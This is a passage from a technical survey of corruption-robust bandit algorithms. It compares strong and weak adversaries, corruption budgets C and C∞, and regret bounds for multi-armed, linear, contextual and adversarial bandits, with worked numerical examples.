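| 100 | 103,000 | 316,000 | 6,300 | 13,200 |
| 300 | 903,000 | 548,000 | 6,300 | 13,200 |
| 600 | none | 775,000 | none | 13,200 |

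A learner that faces a strong adversary must therefore decide in advance how much regret it will accept on clean data. That amount divided by K is, up to constants, the largest budget it can withstand. When corruption is just above this limit, PE-WR may degrade more gently than a learner that assumes a fixed budget, but PE-WR's bound does not show this.

He et al. use the same device for linear bandits. If their learner assumes a corruption budget of √T, its regret is of order d√T for every true budget up to √T, and they offer no guarantee for larger budgets. Their lower bound shows that this cutoff is unavoidable for any learner whose regret without corruption is of order d√T.

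Bogunovic and colleagues had already studied unknown budgets in linear bandits with N fixed actions. According to He and colleagues, the earlier method has regret of order √(dT log N) + d^1.5 C + C² for budgets up to about √T/d. Wei and colleagues note that the C² term is unavoidable in that setting because the adversary sees the action.

Recent work on strong adversaries still assumes that the learner knows the corruption budget C, as Di and Gu do. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, study rewards such as click rates, whose mean is a curved function of a linear score. Their learner judges how noisy each reported click rate is from the number of visitors it is based on, which the learner knows. Their regret bound also requires the learner to know C, although they have in mind a platform that cannot fully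 trust the source of its reports.

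## Is the difference one of timing or of how corruption is counted?

A strong adversary with a small budget can ruin a learner that would withstand a weak adversary with the same budget. The explanation so far has been that the strong adversary moves later. Liu and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which both adversaries plan their corruption before the draw and differ only in which corruption counts against their budgets. They argue that the two explanations are equivalent. The second makes it easier to see which results can be compared.

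### Paying for one action or for all of them

A strong adversary follows some rule g. Given the record of past rounds and the action a that the learner has just taken, it alters the reward by g(past, a). The adversary could apply the same rule without waiting for the draw:

1. Before the draw, it works out c_t(a) = g(past, a) for every action a. It can do this because it already knows the past.
2. The learner draws a_t and observes r_t(a_t) + c_t(a_t).
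3. The adversary pays |c_t(a_t)|, and nothing for the other entries in its plan.

The learner observes the same reward as before, and the adversary uses the same amount of corruption. The record after the round is therefore the same, so the argument applies to every later round.

Conversely, suppose an adversary chooses the corruption c_t before the learner draws its action a_t, and only the corruption of that action counts toward the total. A strong adversary can imitate it by waiting to see a_t and then applying c_t(a_t). The total corruption over the game is C for both.

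For the weak adversary, Liu and colleagues start from a limit ε_t on the size of the corruption in round t, which the adversary must fix before it sees the action. The corruption has to stay within ε_t whatever the learner does, which is equivalent to having a plan with |c_t(a)| ≤ ε_t for every action a. The smallest limit that allows a given plan is its largest entry in absolute value, and the sum of these limits over all rounds is C∞.

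This description lets the weak adversary choose the corruption after seeing the action, as long as the largest corruption it might want has already been counted against its budget. Seeing the action first gives it no advantage, because it could have planned a response to each action in advance. The weak adversary is at a disadvantage because its corruption is counted before the action is drawn.

For example, suppose a learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.01 in each of 100 rounds and arm 1 otherwise, and that in one run it plays arm 2 exactly once. The adversary plans to add 1 to arm 2's reward in every round and leave arm 1 unchanged. In this run, C = 1 and C∞ = 100, but the learner's data are the same under both counts, with one inflated reward for arm 2. A strong adversary can produce these data by corrupting only the round in which the learner plays arm 2, while a weak one has to corrupt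 all 100 rounds.

If the click bot's owner pays only for pages that show the targeted advertisement, the relevant count is C, and the guarantees against strong adversaries apply. A rival who buys a fixed number of bad reviews pays for them whether or not the platform recommends the restaurant, so the relevant count is closer to C∞.

### Comparing bounds in C and C∞

C never exceeds C∞, because C∞ takes the maximum corruption over all actions, including the one played. A regret bound of A + bC that holds for every plan therefore implies a bound of A + bC∞. A learner that needs an upper bound on C can also use an upper bound on C∞, although it may then be more cautious than necessary.

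Neither step works in reverse. COBE, the method of Wei and colleagues, has a guarantee of order √T + C∞. In the earlier pair of games that look the same to the learner, the attack that made it lose about 249,000 over a million rounds totals about 2,000 under C and 500,000 under C∞. √T + C∞ is therefore 501,000, well above the loss. With C in place of C∞, it would be about 3,000, and the guarantee would be false.

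The claim that a strong adversary does K times more damage at equal budget therefore compares budgets counted in two different ways. In the earlier example with ten arms and a gap of 0.5, a strong adversary with 100 units hid the best arm for 2,000 rounds, and a learner that sampled evenly lost 900. The corresponding plan lowers the best arm's reward by 0.5 in all 2,000 rounds. Its corruption totals 100 under C and 1,000 under C∞, so the loss of 900 is nine times the total under C and slightly less than the total under C∞.

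An adversary limited only by C doesn't need to react to the learner. Before the game, it can find the arm that the learner would play least often on average in the first 1,000 rounds if it saw only zeros, make that the only good arm, and plan to replace its rewards with zeros in those rounds. The learner then plays the arm at most 100 times on average in those rounds, so in at least half of all runs it plays the arm no more than 200 times. In those runs, C is at most 100 and the regret is at least 400. The adversary needs to watch the learner only if it must stay within the budget in every run.

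Counting corruption by C sometimes gives a better guarantee than counting it by C∞. When the learner knows the budget, corruption adds regret of order KC under the first count and C∞ under the second. KC is smaller whenever less than 1/K of the planned corruption falls on arms that the learner plays. With ten arms, a plan with C∞ = 1,000 and C = 10 adds regret on the order of 100 under the first bound and 1,000 under the second.

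Some papers use neither count. Liu and colleagues sort earlier work on linear bandits by five measures. The table applies these measures to two plans. Plan A, described above, adds 1 to arm 2's reward in all 100 rounds. Plan B adds 1 only in the one round when the learner plays arm 2.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| C = Σ_t \|c_t(a_t)\| | 1 | 1 |
| C∞ = Σ_t max_a \|c_t(a)\| | 100 | 1 |
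| √(T Σ_t c_t(a_t)²) | 10 | 10 |
| √(T Σ_t max_a c_t(a)²) | 100 | 10 |
| T × the largest corruption in any round | 100 | 100 |

C is always the smallest of the four measures and the fourth is always the largest, but the order of C∞ and the third varies. The choice of measure can affect a bound more than the exponent on the corruption budget does. For example, some of Wei and colleagues' guarantees are linear in the fourth measure. If an adversary corrupts 100 of a million rounds by 1 each, that measure is 10,000, while C∞ is 100.

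### Seeing the clean reward

The adversary may also know the clean reward it is about to alter, as the weak adversaries of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues do. The weak adversary of Wei and colleagues does not, because it changes only the mean rewards, before the environment draws the actual reward. The strong adversary in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) knows the true reward function and sees both the action and the random noise before it acts. The strong adversary of Di and Gu also sees the clean reward of the action taken.

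Liu and colleagues state their equivalence for corruption of the mean reward, but the same argument covers an adversary that sees the reward itself. Its rule is g(past, a, x), where x is the clean reward. Before the round, the adversary can fill in a table with a row for each action and a column for each possible value of x. The action drawn and the clean reward select one cell, and only that cell counts toward a strong adversary's corruption. If a weak adversary sees all K clean rewards, its table has an entry for every action and every combination of rewards. The largest entry over the actions, given the rewards that occurred, counts toward its corruption.

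This information helps a strong adversary little if the budget counts the size of the corruption. Averaging one row of the adversary's table, with each entry weighted by the probability of its clean reward, gives the shift in that action's mean reward. The rest of the corruption is extra noise with mean zero. The size of an average is never larger than the average of the sizes, so the adversary could have produced the same shift with no more corruption by moving the mean directly.

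*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* argues, for a weak adversary and rewards of 0 or 1, that altering a reward after seeing it produces some new reward distribution, so an adversary that chooses the new distribution directly is at least as powerful at the same budget. The mean of such rewards determines their whole distribution, so there is no extra noise to consider.

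Suppose visitors click on an advertisement half the time. An adversary that turns every click into a non-click and vice versa uses 100 units of corruption in 100 rounds, but the click rate stays at one half. To lower the rate to 0.3, it can erase each click with probability 0.4, which uses 0.2 units per round on average. An adversary that shifts the mean from 0.5 to 0.3 also uses 0.2 units per round.

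One technical difference remains. Lykouris and colleagues limit the total corruption that occurs in each run, while the budget for an adversary that shifts means limits the sum of the average corruptions. If no single corruption exceeds 1 and the realized total is at most C, then by a standard martingale argument the averages add up to at most 1.6(C + ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a budget of 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,600. The same holds for C∞. A guarantee against shifts in the mean therefore carries over to an adversary that sees the rewards, with the budget increased to this bound, if the learner can tolerate bounded noise whose distribution changes from round to round.

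In the known bounds, the dependence on the corruption budget is the same whether or not the adversary sees the clean reward. The dilution lemma of Gupta and colleagues covers a weak adversary that sees it. Their lower bound of order C∞ uses one arm that always pays 0, another that always pays 1, and an adversary that swaps the two rewards with probability one half in each round. Because the clean rewards never vary, seeing them gives the adversary no new information.

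The same is true of strong adversaries, since neither the guarantee for widened confidence intervals nor the lower bound of order KC depends on what the adversary knows about the clean reward. A bandit with K arms is also a linear bandit with one feature per arm, so the lower bound also applies to linear bandits. Di and Gu match the lower bound's corruption term up to logarithmic factors against an adversary that sees the clean reward.

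Seeing the reward does help the adversary if the budget counts corrupted rounds, regardless of how much each reward changes. Gupta and colleagues introduce their model this way before they give the more general definition. Suppose an advertisement has 10,000 showings and a click rate of 5%, and the adversary wants to halve the number of clicks. If it sees the clicks, it can erase 250 of the 500 by corrupting 250 rounds. If it doesn't, it has to force a non-click on half of all showings, which corrupts 5,000 rounds, only about 250 of which would have had a click. If the budget instead counts the total size of the changes, both attacks use about 250.

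The worst-case orders are the same when the budget counts corrupted rounds. Each corrupted round adds at most 1 to the size of the corruption, so the upper bounds still hold. In the example with rewards of 0 and 1, every swap changes both rewards by 1.

The factor of almost 2 between the adversaries that Altschuler and colleagues study has the same cause. Replacing a salary that is already above the median with an enormous one doesn't move the median, so about half of the replacements have no effect if the adversary cannot choose samples by their value.

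## How large is the difference in linear bandits?

With K separate arms and a known budget, corruption adds regret of order C∞ against a weak adversary and KC against a strong one. The factor K arises because the learner has to test each arm separately. But arms often share features, so a click on one advertisement is also evidence about similar ones.

In a stochastic linear bandit, each action a is represented by a vector of d numbers, called its features. The mean clean reward is the inner product a·θ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d, where the parameter vector θ is the same for all actions and unknown to the learner. A platform with 10,000 advertisements and 25 features per advertisement has to learn 25 numbers instead of 10,000 click rates. The K-armed bandit is the special case in which d = K and each action has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else.

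Without corruption, the best possible regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms. Liu and colleagues show that a learner that knows the budget can achieve regret of order

- d√T + dC against a strong adversary
- d√T + √d C∞ against a weak one

and that neither rate can improve by more than logarithmic factors. With 25 features and a million rounds, the clean term is 25,000. The corruption term overtakes it once a strong adversary's budget exceeds √T = 1,000, or a weak adversary's exceeds √(dT) = 5,000.

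### Which actions to sample

To estimate θ, the learner must play different actions. Suppose it draws action a with probability p(a), and let G = Σ p(a) a aᵀ, a d × d matrix that measures how well the draws cover each direction. After m draws, the estimated reward of an action b has a sampling error of about √(bᵀG⁻¹b/m). A G-optimal design chooses p to minimize the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b over all actions b.

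That smallest value is d. For any p, the average of aᵀG⁻¹a over actions drawn from p is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is d, so the largest value can't be lower. By a classical theorem, some design reaches d using at most d(d+1)/2 different actions. With 25 features, the platform can therefore learn about all 10,000 advertisements by showing at most 325 of them.

### Randomized phased elimination

The learner that achieves both rates is a version of successive elimination. It takes as input a number Z, which is dC if the adversary is strong and √d C∞ if it is weak. For K actions and failure probability δ, it works as follows:

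1. Epoch k lasts m = 2^(k−1) × d log(KT/δ) rounds. At its start, compute a G-optimal design p over the actions that remain.
2. In every round of the epoch, draw a fresh action from p.
3. At the end, estimate θ by θ̂ = (1/m) G⁻¹ Σ_t a_t y_t, where y_t is the observed reward and the sum covers this epoch only.
4. Discard every action whose estimated reward is more than 8√(d log(KT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m below the highest.

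The term 2Z/m plays the same part as C/N in the widened confidence intervals of SE-WR. To see why Z depends on the adversary, write the estimated reward of an action b as

b·θ̂ = (1/m) Σ_t I(b, a_t) y_t, with I(b, a) = bᵀG⁻¹a.

The number I(b, a) is the influence of a sampled action a on the estimate for b. Corruption therefore shifts the estimate by (1/m) Σ_t I(b, a_t) c_t(a_t), and the damage depends on how large the influence is in the corrupted rounds.

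In the worst case, the influence is d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |I(b, a)| is at most √(bᵀG⁻¹b) × √(aᵀG⁻¹a), and the design keeps both factors at or below √d. The typical influence is smaller. Its mean square over the learner's draws is

Σ_a p(a) I(b, a)² = bᵀG⁻¹GG⁻¹b = bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d,

so its root mean square is at most √d.

A strong adversary can wait for the draws with the greatest influence, so only the first bound limits it. It can shift the estimate by up to dC/m. A weak adversary fixes c_t before the draw. Averaged over the draw, the shift it causes in one round is at most max_a |c_t(a)|/m times the average size of the influence. The average size is at most the root mean square, so the average shifts add up to at most √d C∞/m. A martingale argument like the one in the dilution lemma shows that the actual shifts vary around their averages by no more than ordinary sampling error.

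The regret follows quickly. With high probability, each estimate is off by at most half of the threshold in step 4, so the best action always survives. An action that survives an epoch of m rounds is worse than the best by at most twice the threshold, of which 4Z/m comes from corruption. The next epoch has 2m rounds, so the corruption part adds at most 8Z to its regret. There are at most about log T epochs, which gives a total of order

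√(dT log(KT/δ)) + Z log T.

If the set of actions is infinite or very large, the learner replaces it with a grid of at most T^d points. Log K is then at most d log T, so the first term becomes d√T up to logarithmic factors.

Liu and colleagues add that COBE makes this learner budget-agnostic if the adversary is weak, but adds a further factor of log T to the regret bound. If the adversary is strong, the earlier limits on budget-agnostic learners apply.

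### Why K arms differ by K and not by √K

The two rates differ by a factor of √d in linear bandits, but by a factor of K with K arms. Both are correct because the root mean square can be much larger than the average.

When the actions are K separate arms, the G-optimal design plays each with probability 1/K, and G⁻¹ is K times the identity matrix. A draw of arm b has influence K on the estimate for b, and a draw of any other arm has influence 0. The largest influence is K, the root mean square is √K, and the average is 1. Because the average is 1, a weak adversary can shift an estimate by at most C∞/m, as in the dilution lemma, so the general bound of √K C∞ is too pessimistic here.

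The opposite happens when the actions are all the vectors with d entries of +1 or −1, scaled to length 1, and the learner draws them uniformly, which is also a G-optimal design. The influence of a on b is now the number of positions in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. With d = 100, its root mean square is 10 and its average size is about 8. A weak adversary that gives each action's corruption the same sign as its influence gains almost the full factor √d. A strong adversary does better, but not by much, because over a million rounds the learner will probably not draw any action whose influence is larger than 50. A unit of corruption that the learner observes therefore shifts the estimate by at most about six times as much as a unit of C∞, compared with 100 times as much for 100 separate arms.

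For any action that the design samples, the average size of the influence lies between 1 and √d. It is at least 1 because the squared influences average d and no influence exceeds d. Separate arms are therefore the best case for a learner facing a weak adversary. The two general rates differ by √d, but each rate is for the worst action set against its own adversary, so the difference on a particular set may be larger or smaller.

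### The best action and the clues to it

Separate arms are also the bad case against a strong adversary. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that with only d actions, any learner, even one that knows C, can suffer regret of order dC with probability at least one half. Di and Gu note that these actions are the d standard basis vectors. This makes the problem a d-armed bandit, and the adversary can hide the best arm whenever the learner plays it, as before.

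For the weak adversary, Liu and colleagues take the lower bound from Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. That paper concerns misspecification, where the mean rewards deviate from a linear function by up to some amount ε in every round. One can read this as corruption with C∞ = εT. The argument needs many actions that are nearly orthogonal, and it can be sketched without noise:

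1. Choose 2T vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two has size at most s = √(4 ln(2T)/d). Random vectors of +1s and −1s, scaled to length 1, have this property with positive probability, so such a set exists.
2. Let one of them, a*, be the best action, with θ = Δa*. It earns Δ, and every other action earns at most sΔ in size.
3. Before the game, the adversary plans to cancel the rewards of all the other actions in every round and to leave a* alone. This gives C∞ ≤ sΔT.
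4. The learner sees only zeros until it plays a*. It has T rounds and 2T candidates, so if a* is equally likely to be any of them, the learner misses it with probability at least one half.
5. In that case it loses at least (1 − s)Δ in every round. The regret is at least (1 − s)/s times C∞, and 1/s is proportional to √d apart from the logarithm.

The logarithm matters in practice. With 1,000 features and a million rounds, s is about 0.24 and the regret in the sketch is about three times C∞, whereas a factor of √d would make it about 32 times C∞.

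This adversary is oblivious, so once again, reacting to past play does not change the order of the bound. The strong adversary suppresses the reward of the best action, a*, when the learner plays it, whereas the weak adversary leaves that reward unchanged and hides the information that other actions' rewards give about a*. In a linear bandit, those rewards depend on each action's inner product with a*. With separate arms, the other rewards give no such information, which is why the factor √d is absent there.

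### A fixed schedule gives the protection away

Earlier elimination algorithms for linear bandits used nearly the same design. Bogunovic and colleagues' Robust Phased Elimination, for example, plays each action a fixed number of times per epoch, in proportion to the design's probabilities. Over a long epoch, its data look almost the same as if it had drawn the actions at random.

But a learner whose order of play is predictable cannot achieve the rate √d C∞. Liu and colleagues prove that any deterministic algorithm can suffer regret of order d√T + dC∞. The proof starts from the strong adversary behind the dC lower bound, which corrupts only the action the learner has just played. A weak adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next action, as it could with successive elimination, so it can plan in advance to corrupt only that action. The learner's regret is the same as against the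 strong adversary, and C∞ equals C, so the dC lower bound becomes dC∞.

The same proposition also shows that some deterministic algorithm achieves regret d√T + √d × √(T Σ_t c_t(a_t)²). The last factor is the third of the five corruption measures compared earlier. If the corruption has the same size in every round, this measure equals C, and the corruption term is only √d C. This is consistent with the lower bound, because in the example that forces dC, the adversary corrupts only the rounds in which the learner plays the best arm. If the game ends when the budget runs out, these are about one round in d, so the measure is about √d C and the corruption term is dC again.

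Robust Phased Elimination is also at a disadvantage because its corruption term is d^1.5 C. It gives each action in the design at least on the order of 1/d of the epoch's m rounds, ignoring a log log d factor. An adversary that spends its whole budget on one of these actions can therefore shift that action's average reward by about dC/m. The learner combines these averages to estimate the rewards of the other actions, and the threshold for discarding actions allows for another factor of √d in this step. Liu and colleagues avoid the extra factor by bounding the influence of each draw directly.

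### When the available actions change

The features often depend on the visitor as well as the advertisement, so the set of available action vectors changes from round to round. This setting is called the linear contextual bandit, and its regret compares each choice with the best action available in the same round. Phased elimination no longer works, because the actions in the learner's design may be unavailable, and discarding an action has little use if that action never reappears.

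The standard method without corruption is OFUL, which stands for "optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits". It estimates θ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, and it plays the available action with the highest value of

a·θ̂ + β u(a), where u(a) = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) and Σ = λI + Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ.

Here λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix and the sum covers past rounds. The quantity u(a) measures the learner's uncertainty about action a. With separate arms, u(a) is about 1/√n after n plays of arm a, and OFUL becomes a form of UCB. For clean data, β is of order √d. The loss in a round is at most 2βu(a_t), and the uncertainties of the actions played add up to order √(dT), so the regret is of order d√T.

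Corruption adds at most Σ_i |c_i| u(a_i) to the error that β has to cover. For an action in a direction the learner has never tried, u can be about 1, so the safe choice is to raise β by C. This adds a term of order C√(dT) to the regret bound. With 25 features, a budget of 1,000 and a million rounds, C√(dT) is 5 million, which is more than the learner could lose. With separate arms, raising β by C would add C/√n to the margin for an arm pulled n times, whereas SE-WR adds only C/n.

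He and colleagues fix this by giving uncertain observations less weight in the regression. The weight of round t is

w_t = min(1, α/u(a_t)), with α = √d/C,

and both the estimate and Σ use the weighted data. The algorithm is CW-OFUL, for "confidence-weighted" OFUL. Now a unit of corruption in round t contributes at most w_t u(a_t) ≤ α to the error. The total is at most αC = √d, the same order as the error from noise, so β needs only to double or so.

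The drawback is that the learner learns less from each down-weighted round. In such a round u = w u²/α, and the standard analysis shows that w u² sums to at most order d over the game. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore sum to at most order d/α = √d C, and multiplying by β gives dC. The total regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. If every gap is at least Δ, He and colleagues also get a bound of d²/Δ + dC.

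For d = 25 and C = 1,000, α is 0.005. An action in a new direction gets a weight of about 0.005, and it gets full weight only after its uncertainty falls below 0.005. With separate arms and a large budget, CW-OFUL, like SE-WR, plays an arm with gap Δ on the order of C/Δ times before largely abandoning it. However, CW-OFUL never discards an arm permanently.

The same weights appear in a newer algorithm for rewards with occasional extreme values. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, assume only that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, so its variance may be infinite. They replace squared error by the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, and divide each error by a scale that increases with the uncertainty of the action. Their regret is of order

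d T^(1/(1+ε)) + d T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) C.

If the variance is finite, ε = 1 and the bound is again d√T + dC. If ε is 0.5, then after a million rounds the corruption term and the clean term are each 10 times larger than they are with finite variance. The result is for a strong adversary, which chooses the corruption after seeing both the action and the reward.

The table shows each learner's corruption term, without logarithms, when the budget is known. The last column uses 25 features, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, with constants set to 1.

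| Learner | Source | Actions | Corruption term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust weighted OFUL | Zhao and colleagues | changing | d√T C∞ | above T |
| Robust Phased Elimination | Bogunovic and colleagues | fixed | d^1.5 C | 125,000 |
| CW-OFUL | He and colleagues | changing | dC | 25,000 |
| Randomized phased elimination, Z = dC | Liu and colleagues | fixed | dC | 25,000 |
| Randomized phased elimination, Z = √d C∞ | Liu and colleagues | fixed | √d C∞ | 5,000 |

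### The gap for weak adversaries

The first row of the table is a result for weak adversaries. Zhao and colleagues also have a learner that doesn't know the budget. It keeps about log₂ T sets of data and chooses one at random in each round. Its regret is of order d√T C∞². Ignoring the factor d, this is below T only for budgets under about T^(1/4), or 32 units in a million rounds.

CW-OFUL does far better: its bound implies regret of order d√T + dC∞ against a weak adversary. But CW-OFUL is deterministic, so by Liu and colleagues' argument it can't improve on the dC∞ term. The best known lower bound for that term is √d C∞, which carries over from fixed action sets. With 25 features and C∞ = 10,000, dC∞ is 250,000 and √d C∞ is 50,000. Liu and colleagues listed this gap as an open problem in 2024.

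Liu and colleagues show that two earlier algorithms for changing action sets have a corruption term of √d × √(T Σ_t c_t(a_t)²). If the largest corruption is the same in every round, this is at most √d C∞. The unresolved part of the question therefore concerns corruption whose size varies across rounds.

A second obstacle is that the learner can't always randomize, because the environment may offer only one action in a round. The learner incurs no regret in that round, but it is certain to play the action, so the adversary's corruption of it enters the data in full. That corrupted data may mislead the learner in later rounds that offer a choice.

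Some kinds of context make the problem easier. Bogunovic and colleagues consider action vectors that include random perturbations in every direction. A learner that always plays the action with the highest estimated reward then has regret of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, where λ₀ measures how much the vectors it plays vary in their least varied direction. It doesn't need to know C, even though the adversary is strong. The two games look the same only if the learner rarely plays one of the actions, and here the perturbations supply data in every direction whichever actions the learner chooses. The corruption term still depends on d, because λ₀ is at most 1/d if the vectors have length at most 1, which makes the term at least dC.

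Contexts that change by chance also help. If each round's action set is drawn independently from one distribution, earlier work reduces the problem to a linear bandit with fixed actions. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends this to action sets that follow a Markov chain, in which the next set depends only on the current one and not on the learner's play. For each candidate parameter vector, the reduction finds the action in each set that would be best under that vector, then averages these actions over the chain's long-run distribution of action sets. The averages serve as the fixed actions of an ordinary linear bandit learner. When the learner picks one, the algorithm plays the action in the current set that is best under the corresponding vector. It passes the reward to the learner only after a delay, by which time the current action set depends little on the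 one that produced the reward. The delay is proportional to log T/(1 − ρ), where a ρ close to 1 means that the influence of earlier sets fades slowly. For a million rounds, the delay is about 140 rounds when ρ = 0.9 and about 14,000 when ρ = 0.999.

According to the paper, one benefit of the reduction is that it makes existing linear bandit methods for handling corruption available. If the underlying learner is randomized phased elimination and the adversary is weak, the corruption term should be √d C∞, because the learner still draws a new action in each round and the corruption it encounters is at most the largest on any available action. This doesn't cover an environment that chooses the action sets in response to the learner's play, the case Liu and colleagues left open.

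## What if an adversary also chooses the clean rewards?

In the corrupted bandits so far, each action's mean clean reward came from a fixed distribution or parameter vector. Suppose an adversary also chooses the clean rewards and can change them every round. The learner still observes r_t(a_t) + c_t(a_t), but neither term has to follow a pattern.

*Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a router that chooses a path through a network. Delays change with traffic in ways that no fixed distribution describes, so the clean rewards are adversarial. An attacker that detects packets on the chosen path can flood it with dummy packets, which is corruption after the draw. The attacker's budget is the amount of traffic it can send without being noticed.

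Since there are no fixed means, there are no fixed gaps either. Regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight:

Regret = max_a Σ_t r_t(a) − Σ_t r_t(a_t).

### Two choices, each with its own deadline

The budget limits only the corruption. The adversary may set the clean rewards freely, but only before the learner draws an arm. Otherwise no learner could do well, because the adversary could give the drawn arm a reward of 0 and every other arm a reward of 1. With ten arms, the learner would earn nothing, while some fixed arm would earn at least 90% of the maximum.

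Yang and colleagues fix all clean rewards before the game, while Di and Gu let them depend on past play. When they do, the benchmark has the flaw that Arora and colleagues identified, but the bounds below still use that benchmark.

Two papers on continuous action sets let the adversary perturb the loss after the learner acts. Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses*, study linear losses. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses* (2026) extends the model to smooth convex losses and requires the budget to hold for every possible sequence of actions, not only the one the learner played. This budget resembles C∞, the weak adversary's count, but it doesn't take away the advantage of moving second. The adversary picks the whole perturbation function after seeing the action,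 so it can set the function to zero for every other action, and to zero everywhere in any round it wants to skip.

### When the changing rewards can absorb the corruption

With K separate arms and a weak adversary, the corruption adds almost nothing new. The altered reward r_t(a) + c_t(a) is fixed before the learner draws an arm, so it is just another adversarial reward. Liu and colleagues point out that an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm is enough if it can handle rewards that depend on past play. Their example is EXP3.P, which modifies EXP3 by adding a small bonus to its reward estimates, larger for arms it rarely draws. The bonus is needed because the best arm in hindsight now depends on the learner's random choices, so the estimates have to be reliable for all arms at once.

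EXP3.P has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithms, when measured on the altered rewards. Converting to clean rewards adds at most 2C∞, so the clean regret is of order √(KT) + C∞, again up to logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know the budget or even that an adversary is corrupting the rewards.

This shortcut fails for linear rewards. Suppose the actions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), so the clean reward of the third is always 0.6 times the sum of the other two. If θ_t = (0.5, 0.5), the rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If an adversary lowers only the third reward to 0.3, no parameter vector fits all three rewards. A learner that relies on linearity will then draw wrong conclusions about actions whose rewards the adversary left unchanged.

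The shortcut also fails for separate arms if the adversary is strong, because the corruption depends on which arm the learner draws. The adversary's rule can still be written as a plan c_t(a) for every arm, as in the equivalence shown by Liu and colleagues, and EXP3.P will have low regret on the planned rewards. But the regret we want to bound is measured in clean rewards. The best arm's planned and clean rewards may differ in every round, while the budget C includes that difference only in rounds when the learner plays that arm.

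### One unit of corruption, multiplied by 1/p

When rewards came from fixed distributions, a learner could average each arm's observed rewards and widen the confidence interval by C/n. That average is a poor predictor of later rewards if an adversary keeps changing them, and discarding an arm is unsafe because it may improve. The learner therefore uses importance weighting to estimate each arm's total reward over all rounds.

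If the learner draws an arm with probability p, a unit of corruption on that draw shifts the arm's estimated total by 1/p. A weak adversary shifts the estimate by only 1 per unit on average, as in the dilution lemma, but a strong adversary waits until the learner draws the arm, so each unit shifts the estimate by the full 1/p.

EXP3 usually mixes in a small share γ of uniform play, so no arm's probability falls below γ/K. With ten arms, a million rounds and γ = √(K ln K/T) ≈ 0.0048, the smallest probability is about 0.00048, so one unit of corruption can shift an estimated total by about 2,080. The learner draws an arm that stays at this minimum about 480 times. If the arm's clean reward is always 1 and a strong adversary replaces it with 0 on each draw, about 480 units of corruption erase about a million units of reward from the estimate.

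Yang and colleagues counter this with a bonus that grows only when the danger grows. Their learner is EXP3 with one addition. For each arm it keeps a record q, which starts at 1 and tracks the smallest probability at which it has drawn the arm. If it draws the arm with a probability p below q, it adds

min(C(1 − p/q), 1)

to the observed reward before dividing by p, and then lowers q. The cap is 1 because no single corruption exceeds 1. When the cap applies, q falls only by the factor 1 − 1/C, which is as far as the bonus has paid for.

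The bonus formula comes from the damage the adversary can do. If the adversary spends its whole budget C at the smallest probability so far, q, it lowers the arm's estimated total by C/q. When the smallest probability falls from q to p, the possible damage rises by C(1/p − 1/q), which equals the bonus divided by p. Over the game, the bonuses add up to at least C/q − C, so they cover all but at most C of the possible damage.

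Overestimating arms also leads the learner astray, but the effect is small, because the learner seldom plays an arm with a small p. It loses only the bonus before the division by p. Since 1 − p/q is at most ln(q/p), these amounts add up to at most C ln(1/q) per arm, where q is the final record. With the numbers above and a budget of 100, the total for ten arms is at most about 7,600. In general, the regret is of order

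√(KT log K) + KC log T.

The earlier lower bound of order KC still applies, because an adversary that may change the clean rewards can also leave them unchanged. Yang and colleagues count the learner's own rewards after corruption, which suits the router because a flooded path is slower. Counting them before corruption instead would change the regret by at most C.

### A bonus matrix that never shrinks

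For linear rewards, let the clean reward of action a be a·θ_t, with a new parameter vector θ_t in every round. The learner sees one reward per round and estimates the whole vector by G_t⁻¹a_t y_t, where y_t is the observed reward and G_t = Σ_a p_t(a) a aᵀ uses the learner's current probabilities. As in phased elimination, the influence of the drawn action a on the estimate for action b is bᵀG_t⁻¹a. Its root mean square over the draw is

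s_t(b) = √(bᵀG_t⁻¹b).

With separate arms, s_t(b) is 1/√p. Phased elimination kept it at √d or less by sampling all remaining actions according to a fixed design. When rewards change, the learner has to concentrate on the actions that look best now, so s_t(b) can become very large for an action b that later turns out to be the best.

A weak adversary can shift the estimate for b by at most s_t(b) × max_a |c_t(a)| on average in round t. Methods that predate the work of Liu and colleagues can offset this shift by adding a bonus of αs_t(b)² in every round, where α is a constant. Because s_t(a)² averages d over the learner's draws, the learner then overestimates its own reward by αd per round. The best choice of α gives a corruption term of √d × √(T Σ_t max_a c_t(a)²). In the earlier example with 100 corrupted rounds in a million, this term is 100 times √d C∞.

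Liu and colleagues reach √d C∞ by adding the bonus only when the uncertainty reaches a new high. They keep a matrix B_t, the smallest one that is at least as large in every direction as both B_{t−1} and G_t⁻¹. The total bonus for action b up to round t is α bᵀB_t b, which is never less than α times the largest s(b)² so far. Let S be the largest value of s_t(b) over the game. The corruption can lower b's estimated total by at most C∞S on average, and the bonus has raised it by at least αS². The remaining damage is

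C∞S − αS² ≤ C∞²/(4α),

however large S is.

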